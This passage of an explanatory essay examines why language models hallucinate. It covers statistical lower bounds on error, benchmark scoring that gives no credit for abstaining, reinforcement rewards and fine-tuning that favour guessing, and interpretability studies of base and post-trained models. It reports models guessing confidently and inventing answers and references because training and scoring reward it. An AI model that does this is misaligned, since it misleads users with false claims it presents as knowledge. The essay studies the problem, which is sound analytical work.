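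Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model's error rate can be close to the minimum. They describe one that memorises every answer in its data and guesses evenly among the possible answers to every other question. In the example with 100 million birthdays, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

### The way out through abstention

Suppose a model gives the right birthday for everyone in its data and answers "I don't know" about everyone else. It never hallucinates, which is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large. All of the model's output is above the threshold, since it gives "I don't know" a high probability whenever it abstains. But only about 80% of the training distribution is above the threshold, because the model gives almost no probability to birthdays missing from its data. The difference, δ, is about 20%, and subtracting it from 18.0% puts the minimum hallucination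 rate below zero.

Such a model predicts text poorly, however, because it assigns almost no probability to the missing birthdays when they appear in new text. Pretraining penalises this, so it pushes the model to spread some probability over the possible dates.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for them. These examples reflect what their writers didn't know, and other texts may answer the same questions. To avoid hallucinating, the model would have to say "I don't know" whenever the answer is missing from its own training.

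The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, is therefore easy to misread, and they warn in it that hallucination is not inevitable. In a talk about the OpenAI research in December 2025, Vempala said that post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. (The second incentive claim is that accuracy scoring gets in the way.)

Giving up calibration doesn't prevent hallucination, though, if the model still goes beyond its training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, return to Kalai and Vempala's original setting and ask which property of a model makes hallucination unavoidable. They propose "innovation", the probability that the model produces a statement that isn't in its training data. If all the training data is true, every hallucination must be a new statement. They prove that the reverse also holds with high probability,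 because only a tiny fraction of unseen statements are true and the model can't tell which.

Under the basic assumptions of Kalai and Vempala's original theorem, the minimum hallucination rate shrinks as the training data grows, so enough data might remove the problem. Kalai and Vempala needed an extra assumption to rule this out. Das and Srivastava also find, without that assumption, that more data can't eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates.

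Their result depends on another strong assumption, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This excludes anything a model could work out from a pattern. A model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that nobody has written down before, and the proof doesn't apply to such sums.

### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumption of error-free data only strengthens the conclusion of Kalai and colleagues, who expect more hallucination when the training text contains errors.

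The assumption that facts are random is more limiting. A model that has never encountered Giulia Rossi can guess from her name that she was born in Italy, and it will often be right. Many facts are partly predictable like this, and for them the minimum error rate can be well below the singleton rate. The first theorem still applies, but someone would have to measure err_iiv instead of deriving it. The arbitrary-facts bound also depends on the number of possible answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the theorem's second term is 2 and the bound is useless.

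The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, as when a question asks for a date in a fixed format. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when a fact can be worded in several ways, but they don't prove it. Several wordings would also make singletons harder to count. If an obituary and a parish newsletter give the same birthday in different words, a program that compares sentences will count two singletons where there are none.

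Finally, the theorem assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say error rates may be even higher when it fails. Higher error rates are plausible if users ask about strange or very new things. But if users mostly ask about celebrities, fewer questions will involve unfamiliar names than the singleton rate suggests, and a chatbot may make fewer errors.

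The 20% in the example is illustrative, and the true rate must vary by kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala give two reasons to think that singletons are common even in a collection as large as the web. Developers try to remove duplicates from training data, and in many large collections the fraction of items that occur only once stays constant as the collection grows.

### Experiments with repeated facts

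Kalai and colleagues cite one experimental follow-up, which they say largely corroborates the theory. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often the statements repeated. The share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0% to about 50%.

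Calibration error rose along with the singleton rate, and the bound subtracts it, so even a singleton rate of 100% didn't require an error rate near 100%. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide to what to vary and didn't strictly check whether their results obey it. Their experiment supports the claim that more singletons lead to more hallucination, but it doesn't confirm the bound.

They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer false statements. This setup is closer to a modern chatbot, although the facts were still artificial and the models learned them during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

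Miao and Kearns also deliberately worsened calibration, which should allow the hallucination rate to fall. In one experiment, they trained the smaller T5 model normally for the first two thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same as before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slightly and hallucination stayed high.

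In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination instead. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced it, but only by 8% to 10%. Today's chatbots are built more like GPT-2 than like T5, so we can probably infer little about them from the 40% figure.

The hallucination rates also come from text the models wrote without being asked a question. A model can lower its rate by sticking to the biographies it saw most often, and Miao and Kearns warn that repetition may have this effect. That would not help a user who asks about someone else. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. These initials and employers match Kalai and Vempala, so the two seem to have reviewed a test of their own theory.

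### Invented references

Chatbots are known for citing books, articles and court cases that don't exist. In their first paper, Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting invented cases. Yet they conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretrained models to invent references, because few references should be singletons. Authors want people to notice their work, so even an article that nobody cites tends to appear on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes.

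An example in the OpenAI preprint may illustrate how pretraining produces false statements. Three chatbots were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (2001), and all three got both the title and the year wrong. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. A dissertation is a publication, so its title has probably appeared in more than one place.

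The theorem sets only a minimum for hallucination, so a model can still invent references when the singleton rate is low. But something else must explain why it does. Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity, since a model has to store many other kinds of information in the same parameters. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be the cause, and note that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles.

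"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes some errors to poor models, where the data contains what the model needs but the model can't represent it or has learned it badly. The paper's simplest example is the trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Its prediction depends only on the words "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences. If that probability is 70%, it is wrong 30% of the time on the first sentence and 70% of the time on the second. The average error rate across the two sentences is 50% whatever the probability, and more data won't lower it.

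Kalai and colleagues generalise this to multiple-choice questions with at least C options and exactly one right answer:

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

G is the set of classifiers one can make from a type of model by changing its parameters and threshold, and opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate among them. For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt(G) is 1/2, which again gives 1/2.

Letter counting is a more recent case. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The OpenAI preprint explains that models receive the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, their different answers must come from differences between the models themselves.

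There is much less evidence about invented references. The trigram model's limits follow from its design, and R1's success suggests what V3 lacked. For references, Kalai and colleagues have only the argument that singletons should be rare, and nobody has calculated opt(G) for a large neural network.

Singletons may also be more common than they suppose, because the theorem counts questions rather than titles. A paper's title may occur fifty times in the training data while the answer to "Which paper first showed this?" occurs once or not at all. Users often ask for references this way. If the model can't infer the answer from the title, it is in much the same position as with an unlisted birthday.

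As a remedy, Kalai and Vempala suggest letting the model consult a database of facts when it writes, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data. This could also help to separate these explanations. If a database limited to the training data stopped a model from inventing an answer, the fact must have been in that data, and the fault would lie in how the model had stored or retrieved it.

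## How scoring and fine-tuning encourage guessing

A pretrained model tends to fill the gaps in its knowledge with plausible guesses, but post-training could still teach it to say "I don't know". According to the second incentive claim, post-training often fails to do so because of the way developers score their models. The argument has three premises:

1. Most tests score a model by accuracy, the percentage of questions it answers correctly, so abstaining earns nothing.
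2. A guess has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero.
3. Developers use such scores to choose between models and between ways of training them.

If all three premises hold, developers will tend to keep the models that guess. We can check the premise about abstaining by reading the grading rules, and the one about guessing with simple arithmetic. The premise about developers is much harder to check because it concerns decisions inside companies.

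### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can answer 60 of them correctly without guessing. If it abstains on the other 40, it scores 60. If it guesses on those 40 and one guess in ten is right, it scores 64. Its 36 wrong answers don't lower its score, because a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero.

Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume a finite list of plausible answers, at least one of which is right, and a grader that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. The probabilities the model assigns to each answer being right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero. Guessing that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining.

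The proof doesn't show that the gain is large enough to matter. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, 40 random guesses add 4 points on average, as in the example. Forty random guesses at birthdays, each with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, add about 0.1 points, which would hardly affect a developer's choice between two models. Accuracy scores could explain invented birthdays only if a habit of guessing that raises scores on easier questions carried over to questions where it adds almost nothing.

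Two small OpenAI models show that the gain can be large enough to change a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A second run helps show whether o4-mini led because it knew more. In that run, each question came with a note that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini then abstained on just 1.5% of questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. o4-mini therefore seems to have led originally because it guessed more often. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell by 61.7 percentage points while its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, so roughly 9% of its extra answers were right, close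 to the one in ten in the example.

### What popular tests reward

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined the grading rules of ten tests from four well-known leaderboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; SWE-bench, in which models fix problems in real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from dozens of fields.

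The exception was WildBench, which uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with faults such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Language models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

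The survey supports the premise about abstaining, but some of the ten tests have little to do with the kind of guessing at issue. IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, includes a task to write a summary of at least 300 words without using commas. A model that replied "I don't know" would deserve a zero. The survey also covers only the tests that leaderboards feature most prominently. HELM, the large collection of tests behind one leaderboard, includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. For example, one question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb.

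At least one prominent leaderboard now gives some credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, combines nine tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. One of them is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. As the company explains in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index, and a further 5% depends on a low hallucination rate, which it defines as

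hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. In the 100-question example, the honest model would earn 6 index points for accuracy and all 5 points for not hallucinating. The guessing model would earn 6.4 points for accuracy and none for not hallucinating, because it gave a wrong answer to every question it failed to get right. The honest model wins by 11 points to 6.4. The index's version of Humanity's Last Exam still counts only correct answers.

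### Accuracy and hallucination in current models

If guessing raises accuracy, the most accurate models may not be the ones that hallucinate least. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) supports this with tests of models on 6,000 questions about 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Grok 4 came first in accuracy and GPT-5 second, both at about 39%, but Grok's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. These figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly and Grok about 39%, a difference that a ranking by accuracy would hide.

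GPT-5.5 later reached the highest accuracy at the time, 57%, but its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 still took first place in the Intelligence Index, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis revised the test to remove questions that had become too easy. It reports that on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones, and neither rewards nor penalises abstentions. Carbon scores 54 and Fable 46, on a scale from −100 to 100.

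If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description suggests, we can calculate how often each model was wrong. Fable answered 68% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly, which gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon, with a reported rate of 11%, answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable has the higher accuracy even though it gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

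However, a higher hallucination rate on this test doesn't always mean that a model guesses more. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to the 20 questions on which it abstained, it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Its rate doubles to 100%, even though it makes the same number of mistakes as before.

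In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured hallucination in longer conversations. They wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had a second language model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models being tested had to cite sources for their factual claims. A grading program searched the web, read the sources in full and checked whether each one existed and supported the claim. For programming, it looked for invented packages and functions instead.

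Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, which works through a problem before answering, had a rate of 54% without web search and 38% with it. Both models now have successors. These rates aren't directly comparable with the share of false statements, because a true claim attributed to the wrong paper also counts as a hallucination. On research questions, Opus with web search had a faulty reference in only 7% of cases, but in 29.5% the cited source didn't support what the model wrote.

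On HalluHard, more capable models hallucinated less. The average rate fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for the full GPT-5. These results are compatible with those from AA-Omniscience because the two tests calculate their rates differently. HalluHard's rate is mostly a share of all the claims checked, so it falls as a model learns more. The AA-Omniscience rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so it can stay high if the model makes fewer mistakes overall but still guesses nearly every time it doesn't know something.

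Fan and colleagues also tested when models abstain by asking short questions about niche items, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations. Other questions used the same wording but asked about artworks and papers that don't exist. Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the niche ones.

Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about niche items because the guess might be right. This fits the scoring argument, since a guess about an invented paper can't earn a point. But it also fits the finding that features for familiar names suppress abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Unlike an invented painter, a real but obscure one may appear in the training data often enough to seem familiar.

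### Do developers select for guessing?

Kalai and colleagues cite Google and OpenAI publishing their models' results on many of the tests in the survey as evidence that developers build models with test scores in mind. This shows that the companies care about the scores, but not that either of them ever rejected a model because it abstained too often.

They also ran an experiment that shows how such a choice might arise. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The arrows in the table show the effect of this check. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from two scores that Kalai and colleagues report, one of which subtracts a point for each error.

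| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

Developers evidently consider more than accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its older model o4-mini has higher accuracy on SimpleQA. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models also rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Accuracy scores may still push developers towards models that guess.

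### Rewards during training

Training can also reward guessing directly, independently of leaderboards. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Training then makes attempts that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question. It abstains eight times and guesses twice, and one of the guesses is right. The right guess scores 1 and the other nine attempts score 0, so the average reward is 0.1. Training makes the right guess more likely because it scored above the average, and makes the abstentions and the wrong guess less likely because they scored below it. If both guesses had been wrong, every attempt would have scored the average and the question would have had no effect.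 A wrong guess never scores worse than an abstention, so over many questions we would expect the model to abstain less.

Fan and colleagues cite a warning from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song and colleagues, 2025) that reinforcement fine-tuning, which developers use to make models better at solving problems, can also make them less likely to decline unanswerable questions. If this result holds widely, it supports the incentive view more directly than any comparison of finished products, because the reward is part of the training itself. It would not show that public leaderboards cause the problem, though, since a developer could reward right answers in this way without ever having looked at one.

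The evidence from reasoning models, which developers commonly train with such rewards, is mixed. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning switched on, especially on niche questions, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. They contrast this with *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025), which reported that adding reasoning reduces abstention. However, switching reasoning on and off doesn't test the effect of training, because more reasoning may help a model identify questions it can't answer even if its training made it more likely to guess.

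### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Developers also fine-tune models on examples of good answers, and these could teach guessing without any scoring. Suppose a trainer looks up the year a village school opened and writes a question and answer about it. The answer is correct, but the year never appeared in the model's pretraining data. To reproduce the example, the model has to output a year it could not have learned from that data. After thousands of examples like this, it may learn to answer questions about dates with a date even when it hasn't learned the correct one.

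The trouble in this case is that what the trainer knows differs from what the model has learned. More careful fact-checking wouldn't help, since every answer is already true. The trainer would have to write "I don't know" as the answer to questions about facts the model hasn't learned, but can't identify those questions just by reading them.

Some evidence suggests that this happens. *FLAME* (2024), by Fan and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning on human-labelled data made models less factual as they met new knowledge or unfamiliar texts. This offers an explanation of why chatbots guess that competes with the scoring claim. A company that ignored every leaderboard could still produce a model that invents answers by fine-tuning it on true statements the model hadn't already learned.

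Post-training can also discourage guessing. Meta's training stage for declining questions may partly explain why Llama abstained so much more often than Qwen in Kazei's tests. If so, a company can train its model to abstain more often.

### Raters and reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters have no time to check a specific, confident answer and still prefer it to an honest "I don't know", the chatbot will learn to give confident answers.

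Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, assert that the right-or-wrong grading of popular tests leads to overconfidence when models are fine-tuned on human preferences, but the argument is missing a step. Raters who compare two answers aren't applying the grading rules of MMLU-Pro, and the reward model learns from the raters. For test scoring to have this effect, developers would have to choose raters' instructions or reward models with test scores in mind, or raters would have to treat a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, as the tests do.

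WildBench's grading instructions can place a flawed answer above an unhelpful one. Those instructions are for testing finished models, though, and a company might give its raters quite different ones. A rater who followed OpenAI's published ranking would mark a wrong answer below an abstention, at least when the rater could tell it was wrong.

GPT-4's calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, as we would expect if raters had rewarded confidence, but this doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Kalai and colleagues themselves list human feedback among the techniques that have reduced hallucination. The effect of that feedback presumably depends on whether raters can recognise an invented answer, which is easier for a famous person's birthday than for the title of an obscure dissertation.

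### Are leaderboards to blame?

To show that leaderboards cause guessing, someone would have to vary only the leaderboard score. For example, a developer could train many versions of one model, then let one team choose among them by accuracy and another by a score that penalises errors. If the first team repeatedly chose versions that guessed more, selection by accuracy would be part of the cause. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of selection happens, but they don't test it, and their experiments show only which models an accuracy score would favour.

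Comparing released models provides only weak evidence of whether optimising for test scores increases hallucination. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* notes that the Chinese models Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7-Thinking did badly on HalluHard, with average hallucination rates of 80% and 77%, although they usually compete well with leading models. It suggests that their developers may have optimised them for test scores. But the small models GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had similar rates, 76% and 85%, so the two Chinese models may have known less about the niche subjects in the test.

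Changes to a leaderboard might provide better evidence. When Gemini 4 Argon came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis attributed its gains on the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. At the current weighting, a model that cut its hallucination rate from 50% to 4% would gain 2.3 points, a meaningful amount when the top three models score 58, 57 and 55. Google therefore had a reason to reduce guessing that an accuracy-only leaderboard wouldn't have given it. Customer complaints about invented answers may also have led Google to reduce guessing, and we can't tell from the score which reason it acted on.

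Companies that faced the same public tests have also produced very different models. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, it found that Anthropic's lead came from low hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI owed their positions mainly to high accuracy. Accuracy-based leaderboards may have pushed all three companies towards guessing, but this shared pressure can't explain why some of their models guessed so much more than others.

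## Whether the two explanations compete

Claude Sonnet 4.5 expanded PGGB as "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". Someone who wants an explanation could be asking any of three questions:

1. What happened inside the model during this run to produce the false answer?
2. Why did training leave the model liable to answer like this?
3. Which change would do most to prevent such answers?

Suppose a train derails on a cracked rail that inspectors missed because the railway pays them by the mile. The crack and the pay scheme both explain the accident, and neither explanation weakens the other. But they aren't enough to decide what the railway should do next, since a lower speed limit might prevent more accidents than new rails or new contracts.

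Studies of activations mostly address what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, while Kalai and colleagues address why training leaves models prone to hallucinate. The views seem to conflict when readers take an answer to one question as an answer to the other. For example, *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) cites work suggesting that hallucinations arise from the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, and from its learned representations. But a model learns its representations in training, so this is compatible with attributing hallucinations to training.

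The two explanations make some conflicting predictions. If incentives are the main problem, rewarding abstention should prevent most hallucinations with little loss of usefulness. If the main problem is how models represent and retrieve facts, a model trained with ideal rewards would still make many false statements or abstain too often to be useful.

### The argument for geometry

The best case for treating geometry as primary has four premises:

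1. A model computes every answer from its activations, so whatever made the answer false must be present in them.
2. The activations often contain information that could have prevented the error.
3. Changing the activations changes the answer, even if training stays the same.
4. The relevant structure forms in pretraining and survives post-training, so later rewards do little to it.

A model's activations determine every answer it gives, but that isn't enough to show that geometry explains hallucination. Any habit a model learns in training must act through its activations, so a defender of geometry can answer any evidence about rewards by pointing out that rewards work only through activations. The same reply would make geometry the explanation of a model's spelling and politeness. A defender of incentives can reply just as easily that training set every weight in the model and so explains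 every pattern in its activations. If we accept both replies, both views are true whatever the experiments find.

A geometric explanation can still be informative, but only if it adds something we couldn't have worked out from the training data and the rewards. Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude 3.5 Haiku meets this standard because it predicts when the model will abstain and when it will invent an answer, and their interventions could have shown it to be wrong.

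The evidence that activations contain the missing information covers only some errors. Ruscio and Thompson could correct a failed answer by copying activations from a differently formatted question, but they found few questions where this was possible. Other studies show that activations distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones, which is different from indicating that the model lacks a particular fact.

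It is well established that changing a model's activations changes its answers, but a change that prevents an error does not necessarily reverse what caused it. Che and Li's results also raise the possibility that features that affect answers when changed strongly may have little effect at their natural strength. Testing the premise about post-training requires comparing the same model before and after post-training, which several groups have done.

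### The argument for incentives

The best case for incentives also has four premises:

1. Pretraining pushes a model to spread probability over plausible answers when it hasn't learned the right one.
2. The model could abstain instead, so its design doesn't force it to hallucinate.
3. Post-training often gives a guess a better expected score than an abstention.
4. Models adapt to whatever training rewards, so different rewards would produce different behaviour.

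Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the claim about pretraining, but their lower bound for arbitrary facts doesn't explain errors about facts that appear often in the training data.

A model can abstain at the right times only if something in its activations separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. In its argument about scoring, OpenAI imagines a model that signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, but it assumes that developers could build one.

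Whether the two explanations could compete depends on what the model's activations represent. Cheang and colleagues had little success training a model to abstain when it would otherwise make errors like giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. Further training might eventually help a model better distinguish such errors from correct answers internally, but teaching it to act on a distinction it already represents is probably much easier.

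The premise about scores is well supported for public tests. Outsiders know much less about the rewards companies use in training, which could penalise wrong answers even if public tests don't. Models clearly adapt to rewards in general, but experiments are needed to find out how far a reward for abstaining would reduce hallucination.

### The same model before and after post-training

If post-training creates the habit of guessing, the internal signs of hallucination might first appear then. If pretraining creates it, those signs should already be present in the base model, before any post-training.

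In *H-Neurons*, Gao and colleagues tested this with neurons that predict hallucination. They collected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time. A classifier then selected the neurons, fewer than one in a thousand, whose contributions at the words of the answer best separated the two groups. Across six models, the classifier classified answers to TriviaQA questions with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for one that used the same number of random neurons.

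Gao and colleagues selected the neurons in the assistant versions of the models, but the classifiers still detected hallucination better than chance in all six base models. In most of the models, post-training also changed the selected neurons' weights less than the average neuron's, though the difference was sometimes small. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons emerge in pretraining, and they blame the next-word objective for rewarding fluent text whether or not it is true.

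So a study of individual neurons attributes hallucination to an incentive. Its results are evidence against post-training as the origin of the problem, but they don't distinguish between the geometric view and the pretraining claim, since both predict that signs of hallucination exist before post-training begins.

The neurons may also be detecting familiarity rather than hallucination, as some of the probes may have done. A model mostly learns which subjects are familiar during pretraining, and the comparison with random neurons doesn't rule out this explanation. Amplifying the neurons made models more compliant, but those tests used the assistant versions. The neurons' ability to predict errors in a base model doesn't show that they affect its behaviour in the same way.

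*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on two small Gemma models and also found a handful of neurons that predicted hallucination, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the model and the questions. But 19 of the 22 neurons the classifier chose in one model were strongly correlated with neurons it did not choose, so there is nothing special about the ones it chose.

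Switching off nine of these neurons lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues counted abstentions as wrong, so the model may have abstained more often or given slightly more wrong answers. They tested only assistant models and therefore didn't recheck the claim about pretraining.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that internal structure survives post-training. The researchers compared base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained one probe on the base Llama and another on the assistant version, then used both to classify statements as true or false from the assistant's activations. The two probes' accuracies differed by at most 4 percentage points on each of six sets of statements. Shifting the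 assistant's activations along the base model's truth direction also flipped the assistant's true-or-false answer about as well as shifting them along the assistant's own truth direction.

Post-training did change how the model represents refusal of harmful instructions. When Du and colleagues added the assistant's own refusal direction to its activations, it refused every harmless request they tried, but with the base model's refusal direction it refused only 8% of them. Refusing a harmful instruction isn't the same as abstaining when unsure, but the result shows that post-training can substantially change how a model controls a behaviour while leaving its representation of truth almost unchanged.

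Post-training also affects confidence. *HACK* (2025) measured certainty by the probability of an answer and found that about a fifth of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a certainty of at least 0.5. In the assistant version, about a fifth had a certainty of at least 0.9. We'd expect this if post-training rewards confident answers, although the comparison doesn't identify which part of post-training is responsible. Du and colleagues looked for the cause of such changes in a set of neurons that regulate confidence, but these neurons were largely the same before and after post-training.

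*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) offers a different argument that post-training matters little. Its measure of internal geometry differed by a factor of 52 between architectures but barely changed with light fine-tuning. The paper interprets this as consistent with pretraining setting a minimum hallucination rate. But models with different architectures usually differ in training data too, and light fine-tuning is a poor substitute for a company's full post-training.

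A model might even learn its own guesses. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that models generally scored higher on questions about their own hallucinations after generating them in training. One Qwen3 model's overall score rose from about 65 to 75. However, its scores also rose on hallucinations it hadn't generated yet, so some of the increase must have another cause.

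Most of these comparisons fit a mixed account, in which pretraining produces the representations and post-training changes how the model acts on them. A sharper test would be to train one base model under two reward schemes, only one of which penalises wrong answers. If the two models abstained at very different rates but a probe detected unanswerable questions equally well in both, the rewards would have changed how the models used their internal signal of unanswerability, but not the signal itself.

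### Four cases

How much each view explains depends on the type of error. In one type, the model answers a question that its activations mark as unanswerable. Llama 3.1 8B made such errors on SelfAware, a public set of 3,369 questions, about 30% of which have no definite answer. A linear probe on its activations told the two kinds of question apart with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of the accuracies on each kind, so guessing gives 50%). Yet Llama abstained about as often on the unanswerable questions (24.4%) as on the answerable ones (27.4%).

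Along the direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, the unanswerable questions Llama answered were, if anything, slightly further to the unanswerable side than those on which it abstained. A weak signal therefore doesn't seem to explain why it answered them.

The gap may still be smaller than it looks. SelfAware's unanswerable questions include matters of opinion, hypotheticals and predictions, and the experiment had no text-only baseline to show how well the wording alone identifies them. A model can also reasonably answer a question of opinion instead of abstaining. A small language model identified which replies were abstentions, and only 15 replies were checked by hand.

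If the gap is real, the two explanations fit together well here. The activations contained a signal that didn't determine the answer, much as Nguyen and colleagues' commit-abstain circuit would suggest. Training could explain why, since raters may have preferred any answer to none, or the training text may have contained too few examples of people saying "I don't know". Alternatively, the probe may detect a related property, such as how odd a question sounds, which isn't in itself a reason to abstain.

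A harder type of error leaves no such internal mark. Suppose an obscure abbreviation looks so much like familiar ones that the model processes it like a term it has learned. A probe then can't detect the error, and pointing to a missing basin explains little. The pretraining claim still explains why the model produces a plausible expansion. But a penalty for wrong answers can't teach the model to abstain on this question alone, only on abbreviations more generally, including some it would have got right. Looking the term up would help more than steering or new rewards.

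A model that has learned a common falsehood, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, may be confident that it is true. The scoring claim explains little here, because the model isn't choosing between an unlikely guess and an abstention. If it gives the answer a 95% chance of being right, it will answer even when an error loses several points. The error still comes from training, because the model imitates text in which people repeat it. For a geometric explanation to work, the activations would have to separate what is true from what people commonly say. If they don't, the misconception will look the same in the activations as any other recalled fact. The most direct remedy is to correct the data or train the model on the right answer.

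The geometric view is strongest when a fact appeared often in the training data but the model stores or retrieves it badly, because a shortage of examples wouldn't explain the error. The chatbots' wrong titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation may be an example. Incentives can still explain why the chatbots gave a title at all. But rewarding abstention would at best replace the wrong title with "I don't know", while better storage or retrieval would produce the right one.

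### Guesses or lies

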